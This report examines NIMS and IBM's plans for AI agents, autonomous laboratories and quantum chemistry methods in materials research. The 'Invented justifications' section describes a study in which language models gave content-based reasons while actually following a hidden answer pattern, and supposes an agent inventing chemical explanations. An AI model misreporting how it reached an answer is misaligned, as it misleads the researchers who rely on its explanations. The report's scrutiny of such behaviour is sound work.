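This division of labour makes sense because an LLM on its own may answer a question about a melting point with a number that only sounds right. In IBM's design, the agent can look up a measured value in the database or get a prediction from a property model, and use the LLMs to plan the work and explain the result.

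Takeda illustrated how such agents handle a request with LLMatDesign, a 2024 research system from outside IBM. A user asks it to design a material with a band gap of 1.4 electronvolts. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current, and a value of about 1.4 suits solar cells. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The LLM proposes replacing one element in a known material with another.
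2. A machine-learning model predicts the band gap of the changed material.
3. The LLM compares the prediction with the target and writes a short assessment of what the change did.
4. Using that assessment, it proposes the next change.

After ten rounds, the system found a formula whose predicted band gap matched the target. Researchers would still have to make the material and measure it. The search also makes errors in the property model more likely to matter, because an agent that keeps changing a material until the predicted band gap is 1.4 will sometimes stop at one for which the prediction is wrong. Materials chemists would want an independent calculation before spending a week in the laboratory.

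IBM's agent could handle the same request by using its own database to find a starting material and its own property model to predict the band gap. Takeda presented a video and several customer projects, but no figures on how often the agent's answers are correct.

### NIMS's agent for growing thin films

Atomic layer deposition (ALD) builds a film roughly one layer of atoms at a time by exposing a surface to different gases in turn. Chip makers use it for very thin, even coatings. Researchers have to choose the gases, the temperature and the length of each pulse, and a poor choice can waste days.

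*Development of a Generative AI Agent for Advanced Utilization*, by Kuwada, Arimoto and colleagues, describes an agent from NIMS and AIST that helps with this choice. It uses data from ALD experiments shared through ARIM, the government programme for advanced instruments. The data are sparse and were collected under many conditions, so the developers link them in a knowledge graph. This is a network whose points represent things such as materials, machines and experiments, and whose lines represent the relationships between them. The agent accesses the graph through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI programs to connect to outside tools and data.

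A researcher might ask how to deposit aluminium oxide at 150°C on a particular machine. If nobody has registered that exact experiment, the agent could follow the links to aluminium oxide films grown at 200°C, or to other films from the same machine. It reports whether relevant data exist and suggests past experiments or equipment records to consult.

This is a more modest job than designing a material, but probably a more reliable one, because the agent points to experiments that someone has carried out, and the researcher can open the records and judge whether they apply. Kuwada and colleagues give no accuracy figures. The most useful figure would be how often the suggested experiments were good starting points.

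### The closed loop

NIMS's software for autonomous experiments is free for anyone to use. It began as NIMS-OS, and its developers later adopted the nickname NIMO to promote it, according to NIMS's *Introduction*. Tamura, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2026), in *NIMO*, describe a cycle of three steps:

1. *Selection.* NIMO reads a table of candidate experiments, picks the most promising ones and writes them to a second file.
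2. *Evaluation.* A robot or a person carries out those experiments.
3. *Update.* The results go into the table, and the cycle starts again.

Both files are plain CSV tables, so the loop can include almost any laboratory machine. One of the six systems that Tamura and colleagues describe uses a liquid dispenser whose control program is written in an old version of Visual Basic. A laboratory without robots can also use NIMO if people type in the results.

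Before the search starts, researchers list every experiment they consider feasible, and NIMO can only choose from that list. It therefore never proposes a mixture that adds up to 110 per cent or a temperature the furnace cannot reach, but it also cannot find anything its users did not think to include.

In the desktop version of NIMO, users can leave the result of a failed experiment blank. But NIMO treats every blank row as an untested candidate, so it doesn't use the failure to choose later experiments and may propose the same one again. If a film peeled off because of its composition, the user would do better to enter a very low value.

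The software offers 12 ways of choosing the next experiment. Some search for the highest value of a property, others search for values within a target range, and one maps the conditions under which a material changes from one phase to another. Another uses an LLM to choose, which is useful when the results are descriptions in words, such as the name of a crystal structure. When the goal is a number, Tamura and colleagues recommend a dedicated algorithm instead, such as Bayesian optimisation for finding the best value of one property.

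### How Bayesian optimisation chooses

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results of the experiments done so far. The model predicts the result for each untested candidate and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The less a candidate resembles those already tested, the more uncertain the prediction.

The program then needs a rule for weighing a good prediction against an uncertain one. With a single goal, NIMO's default is expected improvement (EI), the average amount by which a candidate would beat the best result so far, counting any result that does not beat it as zero:

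EI = (μ − f) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f) / σ

Here μ is the predicted value, σ is the uncertainty (as a standard deviation) and f is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z.

Suppose the best result so far is 10, and two candidates remain:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value (μ) | 10.5 | 9.5 |
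| Uncertainty (σ) | 0.2 | 2 |
| z | 2.5 | −0.25 |
| Chance of beating 10 | 99% | 40% |
| Expected improvement | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The formula gives 0.5 × 0.994 + 0.2 × 0.018 = 0.50 for A and −0.5 × 0.401 + 2 × 0.387 = 0.57 for B, so the software tries B. A would almost certainly bring a small gain. B will probably turn out worse than the current best, but it has a fair chance of reaching 11 or 12.

NIMO can also use the probability of improvement, which favours A because it doesn't account for the size of the gain. With Thompson sampling, the program draws one random value for each candidate from its predicted range and picks the candidate with the higher value. If the two predictions are independent, it would choose B about 31 per cent of the time.

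The choice also depends on the uncertainty estimates being right. If B's uncertainty were 1.5 instead of 2, its score would fall to 0.38 and the software would choose A.

### What NIMS's autonomous laboratories have found

#### Battery electrolytes

The first demonstration in *NIMS-OS* (Tamura, Tsuda and Matsuda, 2023) was a search for additives that make a lithium battery's electrolyte work better. Each mixture contained five of 16 additives, which gives 4,368 possible combinations. A robot mixed the liquids and tested 32 small cells in parallel every two hours. The first plate held 32 random mixtures, after which the software used Bayesian optimisation with Thompson sampling to look for the mixtures that let a cell discharge longest. The system then ran for ten hours without human help and later tested six more plates, for 384 experiments in all.

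The best mixture appeared on the seventh plate, with a discharge time of 1,439 seconds out of a possible 1,800. None of the next 160 experiments produced a better one. Nine of the ten best mixtures contained FEC, VC or both, additives that battery researchers already knew to be helpful. This is not a discovery, but it is reassuring that the software arrived at them without any chemical knowledge.

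The robot tested only 9 per cent of the combinations, and a better one could be among the rest. The experiment therefore does not show that the system identified the optimal composition, although Tamura and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that it did. In 2023 the developers had been more cautious, writing that there was still much room for improvement.

#### Magnetic films

A later experiment came closer to a useful new material. In *Autonomous closed-loop exploration of composition-spread films for the anomalous Hall effect*, Toyama, Tamura and colleagues searched for an alloy film that produces a large sideways voltage when a current flows through it, a property useful for magnetic sensors. Each of the 18,594 candidates contained iron, cobalt, nickel and two of the heavy metals tantalum, tungsten and iridium.

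Their machine deposits a film whose composition changes gradually from one end to the other, so a single film provides 13 compositions to measure. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation proposes single compositions, so they adapted it. The software starts from the most promising composition. For each pair of elements it could vary, it averages the expected improvement of the 13 compositions, then chooses the pair with the highest average. One cycle took three to four hours, or about a quarter of an hour per composition. People still carried the samples between machines.

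The search went through four stages:

| Cycles | How the films were chosen | Best result (μΩ cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | At random | 7.9, with tungsten and iridium |
| 4–8 | By software, always tungsten and iridium | No improvement |
| 9–14 | By software, after people removed tungsten–iridium | 10.9, with tantalum and iridium |
| 15–18 | By software, only tantalum and tungsten left | Below 3 |

The final result exceeded the team's goal of 10, a value comparable to those of some of the best films deposited at room temperature. The best-performing film also works on an ordinary, non-crystalline surface, which should make it easier to use in devices.

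The search also shows a weakness of the method. A good result with tungsten and iridium in the random stage, which Toyama and colleagues attribute to chance, kept the software on that pair for five cycles. It found the best alloy only after people reviewed the results and took the pair off the list. Expected improvement should eventually have moved on without intervention, but at three to four hours per cycle, that could have taken a long time. The improvement therefore came from both the software and human judgement.

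It is also unclear how much faster this was than a random search. The random stage covered 39 compositions and the rest of the experiment covered 195, so the software had five times as many chances to find a high value. Toyama and colleagues cite the accuracy of their statistical model, which accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in ten rounds of testing on held-back data. But neighbouring compositions on one film are very similar, so this test was probably easier than predicting values for a new film.

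Better evidence on speed comes from outside NIMS. In an abstract for JSAP's 2025 meeting, researchers at the equipment maker SCREEN Holdings describe searching 70,000 molecules for ones that stick only weakly to silicon, using simulations instead of laboratory tests. Two guided methods, one using decision trees and the other a Gaussian process with expected improvement, found good candidates far more efficiently than random picks. The decision-tree method did better when the starting data already contained many good molecules, but the Gaussian process was better at finding molecules that beat everything in the starting data, which is usually what materials researchers want.

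#### Other laboratories

Tamura and colleagues give less detail about the other systems that use NIMO. One improved the yield of a common reaction for joining organic molecules. Another mapped the conditions under which a drying droplet leaves a ring, like a coffee stain. They give no results yet for a third, a miniature production line for fuel-cell layers.

### Language models in the laboratory

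The systems above use language models little or not at all, but NIMS is adding them. *NIMO Controller* (2026) describes a program that lets a user instruct an AI agent in ordinary language. Through MCP, the agent can call NIMO's algorithms and the laboratory's machines. It can also draft a complete workflow, which the user can inspect on screen as a chain of blocks before it runs.

That inspection is a sensible safeguard, since a wrong temperature is much easier to spot in a diagram than in code. But the agent can also call tools directly from the chat, so a laboratory would need its own limits on what the agent may start without approval.

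### Misread measurements: the A-Lab dispute

The best-known failure of an autonomous laboratory was in interpreting results. In November 2023 Szymanski, Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 new inorganic compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Software proposed recipes, partly from patterns in the published literature, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Other software identified the products by X-ray diffraction, in which the angles and strengths of the scattered rays depend on how the atoms are arranged.

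Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop soon objected. In a 2024 critique in *PRX Energy*, they and their colleagues examined each product and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new material. Some of the software's fits to the diffraction patterns were poor. A more basic problem was disorder. In real materials, two similar elements often share the same positions in the crystal at random. The predicted compounds had each element in its own fixed position, but many of the "new" compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. The ordered and disordered versions can have very similar diffraction patterns, so software that looks only for the ordered version may report a match when the material is actually disordered.

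Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. This answers only part of the criticism, because the critics objected mainly to the claim of new materials, not to the robots' ability to mix and heat powders. The original title of the *Nature* paper referred to "novel materials", but *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition* (2026) cites it with "inorganic materials", which is safer because it doesn't claim novelty.

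NIMS's battery and film experiments largely avoid this problem because their goal is a number, such as a discharge time or a voltage. An instrument can measure a film's voltage even if the film has an unexpected structure. But slides that Masahiko Demura of NIMS showed a MEXT working group in May 2026 also list ceramic powders and metals as areas for autonomous experiments. In these areas, software would often have to identify what the robots had made, and NIMS would need specialists to check any claim of a new compound.

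### Invented justifications

An LLM can also give a convincing reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer. In a 2023 study of chain-of-thought reasoning, Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions after examples in which the correct answer was always "A". The models became more likely to choose "A", but they justified their choices by the content of the questions and hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

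The same could happen with the part of IBM's agent that writes chemical reasons. Suppose it recommends adding fluorine to a polymer, with the explanation that fluorine "strengthens the bonds along the chain". It might actually recommend fluorine because fluorinated polymers appear often in the patents it learned from. A chemist who finds the explanation plausible may trust the recommendation more than the evidence justifies.

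IBM could reduce the risk by linking each reason to a measurement or a passage in a paper, as the ALD agent does with past experiments. It could also test the reasons. If a reason given is that fluorine raises the melting point, IBM could change only the fluorine and check for the effect with the property model or a quick experiment.

### What a joint system could look like

NIMS and IBM have not published a design, so what follows is only one possible design, based on Demura's plan for "AI for Materials". In that plan, agents and a materials foundation model exchange data and commands with automated laboratories.

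Suppose a researcher wants an iron–platinum film with high coercivity that needs less heating. The work could go as follows:

1. IBM's agent searches patents, open-access papers and the instrument data in RDE for similar films.
2. An LLM puts the recipes and results into a table. A program checks the units and ranges, and a person checks the entries that look odd.
3. A property model estimates the coercivity of untested recipes. FM4M's current models do not take recipes as input, so this would need a new model or a standard program for tables.
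4. The researcher and the agent draw up a list of feasible experiments, and NIMO chooses from it.
5. NIMS's machines make and measure the films, and RDE stores every result, including the failures.
6. The agent summarises what happened, with links to the records.

IBM would contribute most to searching, reading and summarising, and NIMS to running experiments and choosing which ones to run. Connecting their systems could be fairly simple, because NIMS already uses MCP for both the ALD agent and NIMO Controller. If IBM's agent also supports MCP, it could call NIMO without a special link for each machine.

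The film search by Toyama and colleagues suggests a first test that would require no new experiments. The software stayed with tungsten and iridium for five cycles, until people decided to move on. NIMS could give an agent the results one cycle at a time and see whether it would recommend the change earlier, and whether it would also recommend abandoning pairs that were still promising. The agent should not have access to the published paper, where it could look up the answer.

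NIMS does not depend on IBM for any of this. It already has its own closed loop and can run open language models on its own computers. It may also get help from other partners. In June 2026, The Quantum Insider's *U.S. and Japan Commit $1 Billion to Joint Quantum and Advanced Computing* reported planned partnerships between NIMS, RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and American national laboratories to develop next-generation autonomous laboratories. IBM's agent would have to compete with any tools those partners bring.

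## What could quantum computing add to materials research?

NIMS and IBM promise only to explore whether quantum computing has uses in materials research. It could plausibly help calculate how electrons behave in a material, or help choose which experiment to run next. IBM and its partners have used quantum processors to help calculate how electrons behave in a protein in water, but ordinary supercomputers did most of the computation, and the best classical methods are still more accurate. NIMS already includes quantum computers in its plans for choosing experiments, although the published searches from its autonomous laboratories are small enough to run on a laptop.

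### Why exact calculation becomes impossible

Electrons determine most of a material's properties, including its colour, its magnetism and how well it conducts. Chemists describe them with orbitals, each of which can hold one electron of either spin, "up" or "down". A configuration is one way of placing all the electrons in the orbitals. With M orbitals, the number of configurations is:

C(M, n↑) × C(M, n↓)

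Here n↑ and n↓ are the numbers of spin-up and spin-down electrons, and C(M, n) is the number of ways to choose n orbitals out of M. For 10 electrons in 10 orbitals, with five of each spin, the formula gives 252 × 252 = 63,504. For 20 electrons in 20 orbitals it gives about 34 billion, so doubling the numbers of electrons and orbitals makes the result more than 500,000 times larger.

The electrons' lowest-energy state, the ground state, is a mixture of configurations, and an exact calculation has to find the weight of every one. The largest standard calculation of this kind covered 1.3 trillion configurations, and a more specialised one has passed a quadrillion, according to *Critical Limitations in Quantum-Selected Configuration Interaction Methods* (Reinholdt, Ziems and colleagues, 2025). A cluster of four iron and four sulphur atoms, with 54 electrons in 36 orbitals, has 8.9 quadrillion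 configurations. Just storing their weights would take about 13 times the memory of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku.

Approximations work well for most molecules because one electron configuration dominates. They become unreliable when many configurations matter about equally, which often happens in compounds of iron and similar metals. A quantum computer might help in these cases.

The results below are in hartrees, the usual unit of energy in quantum chemistry. Chemists try to keep errors within about 1.6 millihartrees, or 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol). At room temperature, even an error of that size changes a predicted reaction rate about fivefold.

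### Sample-based quantum diagonalization

IBM's main near-term method is sample-based quantum diagonalization (SQD), which Robledo-Moreno, Motta and colleagues (2024), in *Chemistry Beyond Exact Solutions on a Quantum-Centric Supercomputer*, presented with results from IBM hardware. It relies on the assumption that a small share of the configurations accounts for nearly all of the ground state. The quantum processor proposes configurations, and classical computers do the rest:

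1. *Prepare.* A classical program finds an approximate solution and turns it into a quantum circuit. Each qubit stands for one orbital with one spin, so 36 orbitals need 72 qubits. The circuit puts the qubits into a state that should resemble the ground state.
2. *Sample.* Measuring the qubits gives a string of ones (occupied) and zeros (empty), which is one configuration. The processor repeats this up to millions of times.
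3. *Repair.* A classical program corrects strings that contain the wrong number of electrons.
4. *Solve.* A classical computer finds the best mixture of the configurations it has collected, ignoring all others.

The repair step is needed because today's processors make many errors. Suppose a molecule has two spin-up electrons in four orbitals, and the processor returns 1110, which has one electron too many. If the orbitals contain 0.98, 0.90, 0.08 and 0.04 electrons on average, the third 1 is the most likely error, because that orbital is usually empty. The program would probably change it to a zero, giving 1100. The averages come from the program's previous solution, so it repairs the results and solves again several times.

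Reinholdt and colleagues point out that in the 2024 experiments on a smaller cluster, with two iron atoms, only 0.44 per cent of the samples had the right number of electrons. About 0.02 per cent of random strings would. The processor therefore provided information, but nearly all the samples needed repair.

A case with two configurations shows what the last step does. If their energies are −10 and −9 and the link between them has a strength of 0.5, the lowest energy of a mixture is:

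E = −9.5 − √(0.5² + 0.5²) = −10.21

The mixture has a lower energy than either configuration alone. Adding more configurations can lower the energy further, but never below that of the true ground state. Methods of this type are therefore easy to compare, because the lowest energy is always the most accurate, even if the true value is unknown.

### Iron–sulphur clusters

Many proteins contain iron–sulphur clusters, whose electrons are a standard hard case for chemists. Robledo-Moreno and colleagues used 77 qubits and up to 6,400 of Fugaku's nodes (its individual computers) to study the four-iron cluster. A year later, researchers from IBM and RIKEN used 152,064 nodes, almost the whole of Fugaku. Their paper, *Closed-loop calculations of electronic structure on a quantum processor* (Shirakawa, Robledo-Moreno and colleagues, 2025), describes how Fugaku used each result to adjust the next quantum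 circuit.

In the largest run, the quantum processor supplied 500,000 samples per circuit. Fugaku repaired the samples, split them into spin-up and spin-down halves, and combined every half with every other. This turned 100,000 different halves into 10 billion configurations, and Fugaku solved the resulting problem.

| Method | Energy of the four-iron cluster (hartrees) | Above the best result |
|---|---|---|
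| Hartree–Fock (a single configuration) | −326.547 | 0.692 |
| SQD, 2024 | −326.635 | 0.604 |
| CISD (a simple classical method) | −326.742 | 0.497 |
| SQD, 2025 | −326.912 | 0.327 |
| DMRG (classical) | −327.239 | 0 |

The density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) arranges the orbitals in a line and keeps only the most important correlations between parts of the line. Shirakawa and colleagues take their reference value from a classical calculation published in 2014. The 2025 result is a large improvement on the 2024 one, but it still differs from that value by about 200 times the target error. Shirakawa and colleagues reduced the gap to about 0.12 hartrees by extrapolating the trend in their results. But an extrapolated energy could be too low, so it is weaker evidence than a calculated one.

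### The half-Möbius molecule

On 5 March 2026 IBM (2026) announced that it and several European universities had created a new type of molecule. According to the University of Regensburg's *A molecule with half-Möbius topology* (2026), it has 13 carbon atoms in a ring and two chlorine atoms, and they made it by moving atoms with a scanning probe microscope. The pattern of its electrons twists by 90 degrees on each trip round the ring, half as much as a Möbius strip, so it takes four trips to return to the start.

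The quantum processor sampled configurations using 72 qubits. Its circuits simulated how the molecule's electrons change over time. The researchers used many short random circuits because one long circuit would have accumulated too many errors. Classical computers then solved the reduced problem and calculated the shape of an orbital that the microscope can also image, so the researchers could compare the calculation directly with an experiment.

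*Exploring pathways towards quantum advantage in quantum chemistry* (Piccinelli, Barison et al., 2026) reports that the team's results for the molecule agreed very well with the best approximate classical methods. This suggests that a classical calculation could have supported the same conclusion. IBM's headline, which states that the team proved the molecule's "exotic nature" with quantum computing, therefore gives the quantum processor too much credit.

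They also extended the energy calculation to 100 qubits. The energy improved, but a classical method working with the same number of configurations still found a lower one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Gizmodo (2026) that the relevant comparison is with approximate classical methods, so it matters little that the calculation was too large for exact ones. He also took the work as a sign that using quantum computers in chemistry is becoming routine.

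### A protein in water

The largest of these calculations covers the digestive protein trypsin, a small molecule that binds to it, and the surrounding water, for a total of 12,635 atoms. About three quarters of the atoms belong to the water. *Crossing the 12,000-atom barrier with heterogeneous quantum-classical supercomputing* (Merz, Shajan and colleagues, 2026) also describes a simulation of the protein T4-lysozyme, with 11,608 atoms.

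Classical computers first cut each protein into fragments centred on single atoms, so no quantum processor handled a whole protein. The classical computers solved the fragments around hydrogen atoms exactly. Two IBM quantum processors, one in Cleveland and one in Kobe, sampled configurations for the other fragments. The largest fragment had 66 electrons in 45 orbitals and needed 94 qubits. Over the whole project, the two processors ran 21,006 circuits in 239 hours and returned 3 billion samples.

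Three Japanese supercomputers repaired the samples and solved the fragments. They also added configurations made by moving one or two electrons in the sampled ones. As a result, many configurations in the final solution did not come from a quantum processor. Classical computers then combined the fragment results into a total energy.

Merz and colleagues report a 210-fold improvement in accuracy. They compare an error of 21 millihartrees in the largest fragment of an earlier, 303-atom protein with an error of 0.1 millihartrees in the largest fragment of trypsin. These fragments come from different molecules, and the error varies a lot between fragments. In another trypsin fragment it was 2.3 millihartrees, above the usual target. DMRG found the lowest energy for all three fragments on which they compared the methods in detail.

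Their method was several times faster than DMRG, but it ran on 128 nodes with graphics processors, while the DMRG program ran on ordinary processors without special measures to spread the work. They attribute much of the speed to their new classical solver. They also say explicitly that the results do not justify claiming a quantum advantage, which would mean that a quantum computer does a task better than any classical one.

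The binding energies also depend heavily on the classical part of the calculation. For trypsin, the first calculation gave +36 kcal/mol, which wrongly implies that the small molecule does not bind. A correction for electric charge changed the result to −131 kcal/mol. Replacing the quantum-assisted method with an ordinary classical one, CCSD, changed the corrected result by less than 1 kcal/mol. For now, improving the model around the fragments would improve the results more than better quantum samples would.

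In September 2026 the work became a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, which recognizes achievements in supercomputing, as Cleveland Clinic (2026) announced. The work fits the award because its clearest progress was in dividing up such a large problem and coordinating the machines that solved it.

### Can classical methods choose configurations better?

In *Researchers use quantum-centric supercomputing to simulate 12,635-atom protein complex*, IBM agrees that the protein method does not yet outperform the best classical approaches. IBM expects better processors to change this soon. Its critics doubt that, because they see a flaw in the method that would remain even with perfect hardware.

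Their main comparison is with heat-bath configuration interaction (HCI), a classical method that also selects a small set of configurations. HCI starts with one or a few configurations and adds a new one, I, if it has a strong enough link to a configuration J that is already in the set:

|H_IJ c_J| > ε

H_IJ is the strength of the link, c_J is related to the weight of configuration J, and ε is a threshold that the user sets. Lowering ε makes the set larger and the result more accurate.

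Reinholdt and colleagues simulated SQD on a quantum computer that makes no errors and samples from the best available solution. They found two problems, one of which is that samples often repeat configurations already found. If a configuration has 90 per cent of the weight, nine out of ten samples return it. For a nitrogen molecule, a million samples produced about 15,000 different configurations, and 100 million produced only 182,000. They estimate that an extremely accurate result, to within a microhartree, would take 400 trillion samples.

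Sampling can also select less useful configurations. In the two-iron cluster, the weights are spread more evenly, so repetition was less of a problem. But SQD needed 50,551 configurations to bring the error below 0.1 hartrees, while HCI needed 4,260 when it started from a chemically sensible guess. With a poor starting guess, HCI was worse than SQD at first and overtook it later. A larger set takes more classical computing to solve, so using the quantum processor can increase the supercomputer's workload.

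Faster hardware weakens part of this objection. Reinholdt and colleagues assumed 1,000 samples per second, so a billion samples would take almost 12 days. They report that HCI solves comparable problems in about 15 minutes on one processor core. IBM (2026) says its newest processor, Nighthawk, can take up to 100,000 samples per second. At that maximum rate, a billion samples would take less than three hours. That is still much slower than HCI, and faster sampling does not make the selected configurations more useful.

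*Improved quantum sampling methods for molecular simulations* (2026) reports that uniform random sampling can also reproduce some SQD results if the set of configurations is allowed to grow. For a stretched chain of eight hydrogen atoms, after several rounds of repair, random samples even did better than samples from the exact solution because they produced more distinct configurations. A good energy is therefore weak evidence that the quantum processor contributed anything. A fair test has to include random sampling and limit all methods to the same number of configurations.

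DMRG is an even stronger competitor than HCI. Legeza, Menczer and Werner (2026) argue in *Hunting for quantum advantage in electronic structure calculations* that any reported quantum advantage should be compared with DMRG. Their group has used it on a system with 102 orbitals, about twice as many as in the 100-qubit calculation on the half-Möbius molecule. AI is also a competitor. *Machine learning for sample-based quantum diagonalization* (2026) reviews generative models that propose configurations.

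#### IBM's reply

IBM and RIKEN answered part of the criticism in March 2026. In *Observation of Improved Accuracy over Classical Sparse Ground State Solvers*, Kirby, Pokharel and colleagues (2026) concede that earlier SQD experiments had not surpassed HCI and similar methods. They designed an artificial 49-qubit problem to make those methods fail.

The problem has three groups of qubits, each with a chain of eight key configurations. Within a group, the later configurations lower the energy only when all eight are present. A method that adds a few configurations at a time and keeps only those that lower the energy is therefore likely to stop after the second. The complete ground state combines the three groups, so it contains 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 configurations.

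Four standard classical programs, including HCI, failed to find it. An IBM processor found all the necessary configurations in 19 hours, using about 133 million samples, and a classical computer then calculated the exact energy. However, DMRG also solved the problem, as did classical programs that Kirby and colleagues wrote for problems of this kind. Kirby and colleagues also found that a classical computer could still simulate the quantum circuits.

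This is a good answer to the claim that sampling can never beat methods like HCI. It does not yet help chemists, because Kirby and colleagues have not shown that any real material has this structure. In the physical problems studied so far with SQD, HCI-type methods have done well.

Better circuits may also narrow the gap on real molecules. *Towards Compact Wavefunctions from Quantum-Selected Configuration Interaction* (2025) describes sampling from circuits that simulate change over time, as in the half-Möbius work. When the bonds were stretched, the selected sets of configurations were almost as compact as those from HCI. According to the paper, the criticism by Reinholdt and colleagues still stands. On present evidence, a laboratory that needs an accurate energy should use DMRG or HCI and treat SQD as a subject of research.

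### Solids and magnets

NIMS works mainly on solids, which can be harder to divide into fragments than proteins. To work out which surroundings mattered for each fragment, Merz and colleagues considered only orbitals within 0.7 nanometres of the central atom. This cut-off works because distant electrons in a protein have little effect on one another. In a metal, electrons move through the whole crystal and their influence fades more slowly, so the same cut-off would be riskier. Insulating ceramics and many battery materials are probably better suited to this method than metals.

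Calculations for magnets also require very high precision. In iron–platinum, the material of the NIMS film described earlier, turning the magnetisation away from its preferred direction takes about a thousandth of an electronvolt per iron atom, or 0.04 millihartrees. The error for the four-iron cluster was about 8,000 times larger. Much of the error would cancel in a comparison of two directions in the same crystal, but researchers would need to show that it cancels almost completely.

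The artificial problem that Kirby and colleagues designed somewhat resembles a common model of magnets, in which sites on a grid interact with their neighbours, but its interactions are much more irregular. Kirby and colleagues see it as a starting point for finding physical models that are hard for classical methods in the same way. Merz's team is also working on materials versions of the protein method, according to IBM.

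NIMS could look for suitable cases in its own data. Some of the Heusler alloys in its database of calculations will have measured properties that disagree with the calculated ones. Researchers could take a small piece of one such material, solve it with DMRG, then see how close SQD gets with the same number of configurations. Accurate results for even a few dozen materials, whether or not they came from a quantum computer, would also help to correct the errors that AI models learn from faster calculations.

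### Choosing the next experiment

In a slide for a MEXT working group in May 2026, Masahiko Demura of NIMS shows quantum computing beside machine learning as a source of proposals for autonomous experiments. The slide contains no results, but it links to the websites of IBM and D-Wave, a Canadian company that builds quantum computers for optimisation. NIMS was therefore already considering IBM's machines for this purpose about six weeks before the MOU release.

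To use such a machine, researchers first have to turn the choice into a series of yes-or-no decisions. Each variable x is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The machine then looks for the combination with the lowest score:

minimise Σ Q_ij x_i x_j

Q_ij is a number for each pair of decisions, i and j. When i and j are the same decision, Q_ij is the effect of that decision alone, because x × x = x when x is 0 or 1. Specialists call this type of problem quadratic unconstrained binary optimisation, or QUBO.

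Suppose a battery electrolyte can contain any of three additives, A, B and C, and a lower score means a better battery. Alone, A contributes −3, and B and C contribute −2 each. A interferes with both of the others, which adds 3 for each pair, while B and C work well together, which adds −1. The score is:

−3x_A − 2x_B − 2x_C + 3x_A x_B + 3x_A x_C − x_B x_C

| Additives | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
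| A | −3 |
| B | −2 |
| C | −2 |
| A and B | −2 |
| A and C | −2 |
| B and C | −5 |
| A, B and C | −2 |

The best choice is B and C. A chemist who starts with the best single additive would pick A and then find that adding either of the others makes the result worse. The method is useful because it evaluates the combination as a whole.

Researchers can include other requirements by adding penalties. If a mixture must contain exactly five of 16 additives, they add a large multiple of (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₆ − 5)², which is zero only when exactly five variables are 1. Temperatures must also be converted to binary variables, and three of these can represent eight settings from 400 to 750°C with the formula 400 + 50x₁ + 100x₂ + 200x₃.

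#### How quantum machines search

D-Wave's machines use quantum annealing. The qubits start in a state in which every combination is equally likely. The machine then gradually changes the forces on the qubits until those forces match the numbers in Q, and the qubits tend to settle into a combination with a low score.

IBM's processors run circuits instead. In one common method, a circuit alternates between steps that mark each combination according to its score and steps that mix the combinations. A classical program adjusts the strength of the steps so that measurements are more likely to return low-scoring combinations. Neither approach guarantees the best answer on today's hardware, so users run either one many times and keep the combination with the lowest score.

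#### What ordinary optimisation can do

A quantum computer is unnecessary for the published NIMS searches. The battery and magnetic film experiments each had fewer than 20,000 candidates, and an ordinary computer can score all of them in less than a second.

A hundred yes-or-no decisions have about 10³⁰ combinations, far too many to list. Because NIMO works from a ready-made list, a QUBO method could let it search much larger spaces, but this wouldn't require quantum hardware. Simulated annealing, which runs on a classical computer, makes random changes to a solution and gradually accepts fewer of those that make it worse. It often finds good solutions to problems of this size in seconds.

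Finding the right numbers for Q is usually harder than finding the lowest score. Sixteen additives require 136 numbers, and 100 decisions require 5,050. The NIMS battery robot had only 32 results before its first choice. If the estimates in Q are poor, the lowest-scoring combination may be a mediocre electrolyte. Developers can reduce the problem with a factorisation machine, which gives each decision a short list of numbers and calculates the pair effects from those lists. It has fewer numbers to learn, but it may miss some unusual interactions.

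Ryo Tamura of NIMS and colleagues elsewhere tried this combination in *Designing metamaterials with quantum annealing and factorization machines* (2020). They used a D-Wave machine to design a structure that gives off heat at wavelengths that pass easily through the atmosphere. They evaluated each design by simulation rather than by laboratory experiment. The resulting designs matched those wavelengths better than existing human designs. This is good evidence for the overall procedure, but it doesn't show whether the quantum annealer was better than an ordinary program at minimising the same formula.

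Even much faster computing would save little time in the laboratory. Each cycle of the NIMS film search took hours, so it hardly matters whether the computer chooses the next film in a millisecond or a minute. To shorten the search much, a quantum optimiser would have to choose better experiments. NIMS could test whether one does by giving the same Q to an IBM processor, a D-Wave machine and simulated annealing, and counting how many experiments each needs to reach a target.

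### IBM's hardware in Japan and its roadmap

IBM's most important quantum computer for Japanese materials research is probably ibm_kobe, at RIKEN. It has a 156-qubit Heron processor and shares a site with Fugaku. The location helps with calculations like those on the iron–sulphur clusters, in which each machine has to wait for the other's results. *Reference Architecture of a Quantum-Centric Supercomputer* (2026) uses that work as an example of why the two machines should be close together. In June 2026 RIKEN also opened ROQUO, a supercomputer with 540 graphics processors for combined quantum and classical work. The University of Tokyo has had access to an IBM machine in Kawasaki since 2021.

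Errors are the main limit on these machines. The largest circuit in the protein work had 5,758 operations on pairs of qubits, each with a typical error rate of about 0.18 per cent. If the errors were independent, only about one run in 25,000 would avoid them all, or about 20 of the 500,000 samples for that fragment. The other samples may still contain useful information, but the errors explain why SQD depends so much on classical repair.

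Nighthawk has 120 qubits, fewer than Heron, but IBM says it can run circuits with up to 7,500 two-qubit operations. In November 2026 IBM announced plans with the chip maker NVIDIA and Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, to study how several quantum processors could work together. It also reported simulations with RIKEN and NVIDIA that were 79 times more accurate than previous work. Like the 210-fold figure for the protein, this measures improvement over earlier work and does not show an advantage over DMRG.

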